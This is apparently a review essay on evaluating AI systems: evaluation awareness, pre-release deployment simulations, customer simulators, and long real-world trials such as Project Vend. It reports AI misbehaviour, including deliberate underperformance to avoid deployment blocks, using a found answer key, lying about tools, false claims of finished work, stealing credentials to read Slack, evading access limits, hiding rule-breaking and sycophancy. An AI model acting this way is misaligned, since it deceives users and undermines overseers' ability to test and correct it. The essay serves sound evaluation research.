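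Vishwarupe and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the OpenAI and Apollo project. They accept that the training reduced covert behaviour under test conditions, but would make no claim about deployment. The experiments show that recognising a test lowered the measured rate of covert behaviour, but they don't provide a rate for deployment, because the models were still being tested when their reasoning about tests was suppressed. Vishwarupe and colleagues also consider the deployment claim unproven for Anthropic's destructive-coding test, since the study measured recognition of the test but did not compare behaviour in matching real contexts.

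### Why capability tests are less affected

Evaluation awareness is mainly a problem for measuring propensity rather than capability. An agent that breaks into a practice network has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the network as a test. Likewise, the 26 per cent recognition rate on SWE-bench Verified gives little reason to doubt that Claude fixed the bugs it appeared to fix. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* also cites evidence that models respond more strongly to signs of a safety test than to signs of a capability test.

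A success counts only if the model did the task the testers intended. BrowseComp is a benchmark of difficult questions that models must answer by searching the web. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that the questions were oddly specific, guessed which benchmark they came from, found the answer key and used it. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that the affected answers aren't straightforward evidence of skill at web research, though finding the key was impressive in itself.

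Test awareness undermines low capability scores more than high ones, because a model that recognises a test may deliberately underperform. OpenAI and Apollo tested o3 for this by telling it that a score above a certain level would block its deployment. The released version misbehaved in 10.8 per cent of runs, up from 1.7 per cent for a version from earlier in training. The model also mentioned being tested more often as capability training went on, but not in a variant of the test where a *low* score would block deployment. Anyone who argues from a low score that a model lacks a dangerous capability therefore has to rule out deliberate failure.

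### What it takes to measure a differential

To estimate a differential, testers need a deployment-like version of each task. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest having independent raters try to tell the two versions apart, then removing suspicious features one at a time to see which ones change the model's behaviour. The result applies only to the version of the model tested. Where deployments vary, testers should try several deployment-like versions of the task. Some tasks exist only as tests, so they have no deployment-like version and the differential can't be estimated.

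Testers sometimes decide they can't draw any conclusion. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its results unreliable.

The developer also has a conflict of interest in choosing the deployment-like contexts. It usually knows most about how people use its model, but it benefits from a small differential and could get one by choosing contexts in which the model happens to behave well. Vishwarupe and colleagues want independent auditors, or the organisations that will use the model, to be able to challenge that choice.

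## Can a deployment be simulated before release?

Realistic test tasks are difficult to invent, but a developer with a popular product already has millions of them in users' conversations with its earlier models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI reuses these conversations. In a deployment simulation, a new model continues real past conversations from their openings by writing the next reply, and testers measure how often the replies are undesirable. The method therefore mainly measures propensity (what the model tends to do) rather than capability (what it can do).

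### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. Its researchers randomly sample messages that users recently sent to GPT-5.2 and keep each conversation only up to and including the sampled message. One shortened conversation might contain a question about a tax form, GPT-5.2's answer and the user's follow-up question. GPT-5.4 then writes its own answer to the follow-up.

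The simulation stops after that one reply. To continue, the researchers would also have to simulate the user, because the real user's next message responded to what GPT-5.2 had written. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that longer simulations did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

Next, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of fault not yet on the researchers' list, and the researchers add any important ones. For each kind of fault, they write a grader, a set of instructions that another model follows to label the replies that show it. They then freeze the graders. If a grader flags 25 of 100,000 simulated replies, they forecast the same rate in real use.

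After release, the researchers run the same graders on the new model's real conversations. They check whether the audit missed an important fault, whether each rate rose or fell as predicted, and how close each forecast was to the observed rate. The graders have to stay the same because a stricter grader after release would make an accurate forecast look too low.

### The error in one category

Williams and colleagues measure accuracy with the symmetric multiplicative error, which is the larger of the forecast and real rates divided by the smaller. A perfect forecast scores 1. For hateful content from GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 25.1 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 39.0, so the error was 39.0 / 25.1, or about 1.55. A forecast of 60.6 would have been too high by the same factor. Ratios suit rare faults better than differences do. In this case, users received about 55%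 more hateful replies than the forecast implied, although the difference was only about 14 cases per 100,000.

A count of zero would make the ratio infinite, so the researchers add half a case to each count before dividing. If *K* of *N* replies are flagged, they use a rate of (*K* + ½) / (*N* + 1). No flags in 200,000 replies therefore gives a rate of about 0.25 per 100,000.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. The first assumed that nothing would change from GPT-5.2, whose real rate for hateful content was 17.9. Its error was 2.18. The second used OpenAI's existing test of difficult prompts, which consists of real requests that had led earlier models to misbehave. Scores on that test are far higher than failure rates in ordinary use, so they converted the scores using the relationship between scores and real rates for three earlier models. This gave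 an estimate of 18.6 for hateful content, with an error of 2.10.

### How well the forecasts did

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracks 20 categories of fault. Eleven concern forbidden or harmful content, and the other nine include lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that the model has not done. The researchers made the GPT-5.4 forecasts without seeing the real results, and reconstructed the forecasts for the three earlier releases afterwards.

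The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. In the nine categories that also had a difficult-prompt test, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them (92 per cent), and the difficult prompts did so for 7 (54 per cent). Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right for 84 per cent of such changes.

The gap between the two methods is partly due to one category, extremism. No model failed any of the difficult prompts about extremism, so that test could not predict the direction of change, and Williams and colleagues counted all three extremism cases as errors. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Including the category was still reasonable, because a test that no model fails is of little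 use for tracking changes.

The forecasts of exact rates were more uneven. The table gives six of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate | Error of forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 | 3.18 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.00 | 1.57 |
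| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.55 | 2.18 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.74 | 1.13 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.53 | 1.20 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 20.7 | 3.20 |

The simulation was most accurate for lying about tools. The rate more than tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. It was least accurate for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast suggested that this fault had nearly disappeared, but it had become three times as common. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

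On the statistical score the researchers had chosen in advance, the simulation's average error across all 20 categories was no better than if they had assumed nothing would change. The simulation had the lower error in 11 categories, which included 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 but only 3 of the other 9. Some pattern like this is inevitable, because assuming no change can't be far wrong when a rate barely changes. But a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, so it can't trust the simulation only for those.

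Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale. A forecast of no change would probably correlate well with the real rates too, because some faults are always common and others always rare.

The researchers publicly registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but one day before they looked at the real results. They therefore couldn't have fitted the new forecasts to those results. The March forecasts did not beat either of the simpler methods by a statistically significant margin. In the final analysis, the simulation narrowly beat the difficult prompts (*p* = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as confirmation, because they had corrected two mistakes after seeing the results. Both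 mistakes had favoured the simulation. The researchers published the full history of the forecasts and corrections.

The audit for unlisted faults has succeeded once. When the researchers simulated the release of GPT-5.1 after the fact, the audit found calculator hacking, which that model had introduced. The old conversations contained no examples of it for the model to copy, so the fault must have come from the new model. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied, and it was relatively common, so finding it is weak evidence about how many subtler faults an audit would miss.

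### Unfaithful replays and changing users

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model runs, or because people ask the new model for different things. Williams and colleagues separated these causes after release by giving GPT-5.4 the openings of its own real conversations. In that replay, both the model and the requests match real use, so apart from chance, any difference between the replay's rate and the real rate comes from the test environment. They also compared this replay with the original one, which used GPT-5.2's conversations. The model and the environment are the same in both replays, so the difference between their rates comes from the change in requests.

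The two errors multiply and can partly cancel. In an invented example, a fault actually occurs 40 times per 100,000 replies. Replaying the new model's own conversations gives 20, because the environment halves the rate. Replaying the old conversations gives 30, because the old requests provoked the fault more often. The forecast of 30 is too low by a factor of 1.33, whereas the environment alone would have made it too low by a factor of 2.

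For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated the replies with different software from the live service. They say they have since corrected this. If they are right, better engineering should remove the most extreme errors, but only forecasts for later releases can confirm that.

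Changes in what users ask for may be harder to deal with. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI was also adjusting its models' instructions during those weeks, so not all of the variation came from users. The researchers now think the most recent conversations would have given better forecasts than the longer periods they sampled.

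### Whether a replay looks like a test

Real openings should contain few of the clues that let models recognise a test. To check this, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read transcripts and judge whether each came from a test or from real use. It correctly labelled as tests 98.9 to 100 per cent of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests, which ranged from scheming scenarios to SWE-bench. It often relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

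OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.38 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones as tests. In most of the real conversations it labelled this way, people were trying out the model or doing school assignments. The model's own reasoning stated that it was being evaluated in 1.2 and 26.8 per cent of samples from the two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations. On every measure, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one.

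In this experiment, GPT-5.2 replayed its own conversations. In a real forecast, a new model continues a conversation that contains its predecessor's replies, and the change of style could itself be a clue. The experiment didn't measure this effect.

### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

Testers can replay a chat from its text alone, but an agent fixing a bug may make hundreds of tool calls to files and services that have changed since the original task. Restoring all of those files and services to their original state is often impractical. Connecting an unreleased model to the live systems would be dangerous, because it could delete data or leak secrets during the test.

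Williams and colleagues instead had a second model, GPT-5.4, make up the tools' responses. They had GPT-5.5 continue about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. To test how realistic the results were, they showed another copy of GPT-5.4 the real continuation of a task beside the simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated version only 11.6 per cent of the time.

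They then gave the model playing the tools four kinds of help:

- the record of the original task, so that it could give the same response to the same request, including any temporary failure
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could safely run commands
- a searchable collection of earlier tool calls and the responses to them
- read-only access to network services

With all four, the judge chose the simulated version 49.5 per cent of the time, almost the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

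The researchers had spent eight rounds refining the instructions for both the simulator and the judge, so the result shows only that this judge could no longer tell the difference. In a later test, a newer judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, chose the simulated version 42 per cent of the time. A convincing simulation could still produce the wrong rate of misbehaviour. OpenAI checked this by having GPT-5.4 replay its own tasks, and reports that the rates of misaligned behaviour differed from the real ones by slightly less than the margin of error.

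### Forecasts in later releases

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies the method to an actual release. OpenAI replayed ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often GPT-5.6 Sol would produce forbidden content, and found that the overall rate would be about the same as for GPT-5.5. The main exceptions were sexual content, which OpenAI expected to rise from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of replies, and harmful replies about mental health, expected to fall from 0.03 to 0.02 per cent. OpenAI compared two simulations, rather than a simulation and real use, so that errors common to both simulations would largely cancel.

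OpenAI also checked the environment before release by replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations. The median error was 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, the step that makes the method accountable, because it had since changed the simulation too much.

Real use gives some support to the forecast for coding agents. In simulations of tasks from OpenAI's staff, GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI found increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's real use of the model. But some of the simulations began from staff use of an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast did not rely only on the old model's traffic.

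OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra, the company's next major model, with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 54,218 staff tasks. Astra received 34 flags for actions of that severity or worse, and Sol received 73. In one flagged case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat system.

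Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6 per cent of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original traffic. The last figure isn't directly comparable because the original traffic came from several models, but the difference suggests that some models may recognise replayed agent tasks as tests. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer severe flags. This check helps, but it can't exclude tasks in which a model recognised the test and didn't mention it.

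### Public conversations as a substitute

Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which invented the method, wrote the graders, and holds the private conversations needed to check the forecasts. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the main study. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests a version that outsiders could run, but Sheahan and Carroll both work on the OpenAI project, so this isn't independent confirmation either.

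They used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024, which users had shared in exchange for free access. They had five newer OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of them, then compared the rates of 19 kinds of fault in those replies with the rates in real use. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 3 on average, and 95 per cent were within a factor of about 11. In a direct comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations.

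That is surprisingly good considering the age of the data. WildChat even reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to its real rate. But an outsider who found a fault 10 times per 100,000 replies could conclude only that the real rate was probably between 1 and 110 per 100,000.

Forecasts were much worse for six faults that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. They report errors about 37 times as large as for the other categories. The size of this gap is doubtful, because those six faults make up most of the eight misalignment categories, for which the same study gives an average error of only 3.6. The two numbers must come from different calculations. Larger errors for these faults are still plausible, because WildChat consists mostly of short chats. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two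 user messages, and 3 per cent contained only a greeting.

Outside testers usually can't see a commercial model's private reasoning, which the graders use to judge whether the model is being deceptive. Without that reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, although it roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty.

Researchers can also use public conversations to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models by four developers, and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. This may be because everyday faults are a good guide to serious ones. But Petri's overall score may instead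 mostly reflect everyday faults, in which case the agreement is only weak evidence about serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right.

### Simulated customers at a bank

A company that deploys an agent can also simulate its own customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Brazilian digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents with a simulator called Snowglobe. Two of the researchers work for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe. The simulator invents customers who respond to the agent over several turns, which OpenAI's replays can't do. It also makes up the results of the agent's tool calls.

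Nubank first tried the simulator on four versions of an agent that answered questions about card deliveries. All four had already served real customers, so the researchers could compare 250 simulated conversations per version with 1,000 real ones. The table gives the average percentage of five checks that each version failed.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
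| Real customers | 40.8 | 43.7 | 36.3 | 29.7 |
| Snowglobe | 33.1 | 55.6 | 33.8 | 30.3 |
| Simpler simulator | 45.3 | 43.2 | 37.9 | 45.7 |

Snowglobe correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the middle two, which it scored almost equally. A random ranking of the four versions would get the best and worst right one time in 12, so this result is encouraging but not strong evidence. The simpler simulator, which used two copies of a leading model with written instructions, ranked the best version last.

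Snowglobe's simulated customers also wrote far more than real ones, with a median of 111 words per conversation compared with 19. Staff who knew the service well identified 35 of 50 simulated conversations as simulated. Wordy customers could make an agent look better than it is, because they may supply details that real people would leave out, as many people did in the medical study by Bean and colleagues.

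Nubank then used the simulator to develop a new agent that handled more kinds of card request. The first version failed a check for unnecessary transfers to human staff in 22.4 per cent of simulated conversations. Two revisions raised this rate to 34 per cent, and the fifth version lowered it to 16 per cent. The team could therefore reject the worse revisions before any customer used them.

Only a live trial could show how customers would react. In that trial, the new delivery agent increased the share of customers who finished without asking for a person by 4.9 percentage points compared with the old agent. It also raised a satisfaction score, the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not, by 36.69 points. These results don't confirm the simulated improvement, because the simulation compared versions of the new agent with each other, not with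 the old agent. The simulation also didn't forecast satisfaction.

A later trial tested the simulator's use in choosing a model. In simulation, the open model Qwen3.5 left fewer conversations incomplete than the existing model did (22.6 against 37.6 per cent), but it failed far more often at retrieving information (35.2 against 2.4 per cent). After the simulation revealed this weakness, the team improved Qwen3.5's instructions and tried it with customers. The share who finished without asking for a person rose by another 8.82 percentage points, but satisfaction did not measurably change. Nubank's simulated tools do not connect to the bank's own systems, so the simulation does not test slow responses, lasting changes to accounts or faults in those systems.

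### What past conversations leave out

A replay can find only faults that its openings provoke. A simulation of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling, which could make rarer failures measurable.

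Sampling more old conversations wouldn't reveal requests that nobody has made yet. Those conversations reflect what people thought the old model could do. If a new model can find unknown security flaws by itself, or comes with a tool its predecessor lacked, people will ask it to do things that don't appear in last month's traffic. Williams and colleagues say their results provide no evidence that the simulation would be accurate after such a sudden change.

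Expert misuse is the most serious omission, because it is the main concern of dangerous-capability testing. None of the 20 categories specifically covers biological weapons or hacking, although the two for help with wrongdoing would include some of these requests. The ChatGPT sample covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models. It leaves out temporary chats, business accounts and the API, any of which a careful attacker might prefer. An attacker would also reword a request after a refusal, but the simulation ends after one reply. The simulation doesn't try to elicit the model's full capabilities either, so a low forecast can't support an argument that the model is incapable of causing harm.

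Tests of GPT-6 Astra found behavior that a replay could miss. UK AISI gave the model very difficult simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. Its methods included writing malicious code for an open-source project and inventing identities to deceive the project's developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. It often considered that the setting might be simulated, so UK AISI is unsure whether it would do the same on real systems. A sample of everyday coding work would rarely, if ever, have given the model an opportunity for such attacks.

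## What does sustained testing in real settings find that standard tests miss?

When a new model is much better than the last one, people may give it longer jobs and more access, and check its work less often. This happened inside Anthropic in early 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which the company later shared only with selected partners. Anthropic tested the model intensively just before its staff began using it and monitored their use afterwards, so the case allows a fairly direct comparison between standard tests and long observation.

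### One day of review, then weeks of use

Anthropic's staff could previously use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos Preview improved so much in training that the company first kept it out of agentic tools such as Claude Code for 24 hours. During that time, a small group checked whether the model might act against Anthropic from inside the company's systems.

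The group ran about a dozen sets of tests at once. In an automated audit, another model invented scenarios and played the user. The group also ran a version that suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test. It also tested for deliberate underperformance and skill at evading safeguards. It replayed a week of real coding requests from staff, much as OpenAI does in its deployment simulations. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

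The model refused to steal either, and the group found no evidence that it was consistently pursuing harmful goals. But the model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden task without alerting a monitor, and it sometimes claimed to have done work it hadn't. The group recommended going ahead, and staff began using the model on 24 February.

Anthropic then recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal use. Mythos Preview got around limits on its access and found credentials the company had deliberately withheld from it. It published an employee's technical material on a public site. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, it stopped similar evaluations that other people were running. In rare cases it tried to hide that it had broken a rule. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its assigned tasks, not pursuing a hidden aim. The company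 acknowledges that the 24-hour review missed the most concerning behaviours.

Nearly all of the incidents involved early versions of the model, and Anthropic adjusted its training several times in response. The final version still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake, but Anthropic has not seen it repeat the severe misbehaviour.

### Why the review missed the incidents

Some of the behaviour was too rare for a one-day review. Anthropic's automated monitoring of staff use found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01 per cent of the model's outputs, and clearly dishonest behaviour in less than 0.0002 per cent. By the 3/*n* rule for clean tests, reviewers would need about 1.5 million outputs from ordinary work to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing behaviour that occurs in 0.0002 per cent of outputs.

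The review also lacked many of the conditions that set off the behaviour. Mythos Preview most often tried to get around a restriction when it lacked the access it needed for a task, or when an outage or a bug stopped it from working. The automated audit was poor at simulating long sessions on networked computers, where these problems occur. Anthropic also describes a trade-off in the review's design, because restricting the model to a small group reduced both the risk of damage and the variety of work the model did.

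Standard tests of Mythos Preview's tendencies may have been accurate and still given the wrong impression. On all of them, every version that staff had used looked safer than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic thinks this improvement was real, but its staff trusted the new model with harder tasks, more powerful tools and less supervision. If a new model misbehaves half as often per task but staff give it six times as many unsupervised tasks, they will see three times as many incidents. A benchmark that gives both models the same tasks can measure the drop in misbehavior per task but not the effect of assigning more unsupervised tasks.

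During training, the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05 per cent of episodes. This concerned Anthropic, but the company couldn't tell whether the behaviour would carry over to real work until staff used the model.

Anthropic has since built new tests from the incidents. In one, researchers took real coding sessions in which a model had acted destructively, cut each session off just before that point, and had models continue from there. Mythos Preview acted destructively less often than Opus 4.6, although the size of the difference depended heavily on which model's sessions the researchers used. Both models acted destructively less than half the time, so a single replay of a known incident would more often than not have shown no destructive action. Researchers can use tests like this to check whether a known fault has gone away, but they are much less likely to find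 a new one this way.

### A simulated shop and a real one

Before helping Anthropic set up the office shop in Project Vend, Andon Labs built a simulated version of the same job. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave models $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. The agent had to find suppliers, order stock by email and set prices. Another model wrote the suppliers' replies. A formula calculated each day's sales from the prices, product range, season, weather and day of the week, without simulating individual customers.

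Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging $2,218 in cash and inventory at the end, compared with $844 for a person who tried the task once. But in its worst run it sold nothing, and every model failed in some runs. These failures usually began when the agent assumed an order had arrived on the morning it was due, couldn't find the goods, and got sidetracked instead of checking again later. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to close the business and then to report the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

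Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first month of the real shop, which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran at a loss in spring 2025. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real machines at several companies, with more than 500 users and six models. The table compares the faults in the simulation with those in the real shops.

| Fault | Simulation | Real shops |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track of the facts | Treated orders as delivered before they arrived | Told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist |
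| Escalating language | Sent a supplier increasingly extreme legal threats | Described a delay over refunds as an apocalypse |
| Giving in to customers | Could not occur, because a formula replaced the customers | Gave goods away and sold $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 |
| Inventing things to satisfy a questioner | Not reported | Made up a purchasing tool and a four-person pricing team |

The simulation predicted the first two faults fairly well. It could not predict that agents would give in to customers, which Andon Labs considers a main reason none of its agents made a meaningful profit. It also gave little warning of the strangest episode in Anthropic's shop, when the agent claimed for about a day to be a person in a blue blazer who would deliver orders by hand. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered it.

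The models and tools differed, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. The first real shop was also partly simulated, since Andon Labs played the wholesaler and the agent's email tool couldn't send real emails.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which newer models with better tools did much better. One of the most effective changes was to make the agent research prices and delivery times before quoting them. But customers still found new problems, including two that a benchmark designer would be unlikely to think of. The agent was ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a price fixed in advance, which a 1958 American law forbids. It also offered an employee a job as a security guard at less than California's minimum wage.

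Once testers know which complications matter, they can add them to a simulation. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the newer version of the benchmark includes adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds.

### Publishing an app

Unlike the shop experiments, which gave an agent a continuing job, Kapoor and colleagues gave an agent a single real task with a clear end: build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They were mainly interested in the bureaucracy around the programming, such as security certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and Apple's review. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had its own computer, email account and developer account. Kapoor and colleagues told it that this was a test and that they would count avoidable requests for help.

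The agent took about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple's decision came ten days later, and the app is now in the store. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app and the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had decided. Partway through, the agent found a cheaper way to check, unprompted, which cut the cost from $35 to $3 an hour.

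People stepped in five times. Four of these were unavoidable because either Apple's rules required a person or the agent's software had crashed. The fifth was avoidable. The agent couldn't find login details it had received earlier, though it recovered after asking for help.

When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up, although it had asked for help with other missing information. Kapoor and colleagues checked its progress every day but found this only when they reviewed the logs later. Apple approved the app without catching the invented number or a sound switch that did nothing.

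Like other open-world evaluations, the experiment can't measure reliability or rank models from a single run, and human help makes it hard to tell how much the agent achieved on its own. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that not counting the crash against the agent was a judgement call. By counting requests for help, they may also have encouraged the agent to invent the phone number. Apple's reviewers raised no substantial objections, so the experiment doesn't show how the agent would handle a rejection. The agent also spent nearly all of the ten days waiting, so the task was less demanding than its length suggests.

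### Reading the logs

Long tests produce more text than people can read. Kapoor and colleagues note that the logs of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method for analysing these logs that starts with a specific question, such as whether a score reflects real ability, whether that ability will carry over to a deployment, or whether the agent did something dangerous during the task.

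Which errors matter most depends on what evaluators want to know. If they are looking for cases in which an agent deleted a database, misses matter more than false alarms, because evaluators can easily check the few cases the search flags. If they want to know how much a habit lowers an agent's success rate, false alarms matter as much as misses.

Next, evaluators make sure the logs are complete enough to answer the question. For example, they can't tell whether an agent cheated unless they have its full instructions. They read a sample of logs and write precise rules for labelling the behaviour. A language model then applies the rules to the remaining logs. People check some of the labels, preferably on logs that nobody used to write the rules. Finally, evaluators compare how often the behaviour appears in successful and failed runs.

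Kirgis and colleagues tried this on τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent has to help a simulated airline customer while following company policy. They tested 13 models on 50 tasks, using a score that estimates how often an agent succeeds at a task five times out of five. Half of the tasks turned out to be faulty because the official answer contradicted the policy, the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous, or the database or grading was wrong.

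When the researchers removed the 25 faulty tasks from the original 50, the average score rose from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent. Both scores amount to about 10 tasks, so the agents had hardly ever passed the faulty tasks reliably. Some increase was inevitable, because the researchers had begun by looking for tasks that nearly every agent failed. But they also checked each fault by hand, and a buyer who relied on the original score would have badly underestimated the agents.

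The benchmark's logs also showed a weakness that its overall scores did not. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break company policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same overall score, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. The same weakness lost money for the real shops. Testers could therefore learn some of what long observation finds from standard tests, if they read the logs as closely.

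Kirgis and colleagues defend log analysis against the objection that designers should simply build better benchmarks. They doubt that anyone can anticipate every shortcut an agent will find. They also answer the objection that a shortcut that works is still a success. A benchmark is supposed to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, they reply, and the same shortcut might fail or cause harm there.

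The third objection is that language models make mistakes when they read logs, just as they do when they act as agents. Kirgis and colleagues argue that spotting a described behaviour is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. That is plausible, but a model reading logs also needs enough context. Andon Labs uses models to monitor its shops in real time, and to save money it gives them only short, overlapping stretches of conversation. These models often can't verify whether an agent is telling the truth, so the company periodically has another model examine much longer stretches.

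### When users liked the wrong thing

Evidence from real users can mislead too. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before OpenAI released the update, the results of its standard tests generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares the results with those from the old version. The users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers who had spent time with the model thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not specifically flag sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. The company went with the users' response and released the update.

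The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. OpenAI had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It then judged the update partly by the same kind of ratings. If people reward flattery, a trial based on their ratings will favour a flattering model, however many people take part. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how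 people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Mythos Preview was also popular with Anthropic's staff, so a satisfaction survey might have been encouraging even while the incidents were happening. Anthropic found the problems by looking for harmful actions in the records, a method that didn't depend on whether users were pleased.

OpenAI now says it will block a release over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good, and will give more weight to hands-on testing. That is reasonable, but its account leaves out how often expert testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. Without that figure, nobody can tell how reliably a tester's sense that a model is "slightly off" predicts a real problem.

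### What time, users and tools each add

Longer tests can reveal rare faults and show how small mistakes compound. In Backlund and Petersson's simulation, when agents stopped selling was only weakly correlated with when their working memory filled up (0.17). More often, an agent misread one delivery and made things worse with every later step. Testers can get this benefit without a real setting, as the simulation covered months of trading in five to ten hours.

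Real users are harder to replace, because they make requests that no designer would think of. People usually tried to trick the agent several times a day at each site with an Andon Labs machine. Users' behavior also changes over time. During the second phase of its shop, Anthropic noticed that staff had grown tired of pressing for discounts and playing tricks, so it handed an installation over to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*. A month with few problems may mean that the agent has improved, or only that people have stopped trying to fool it.

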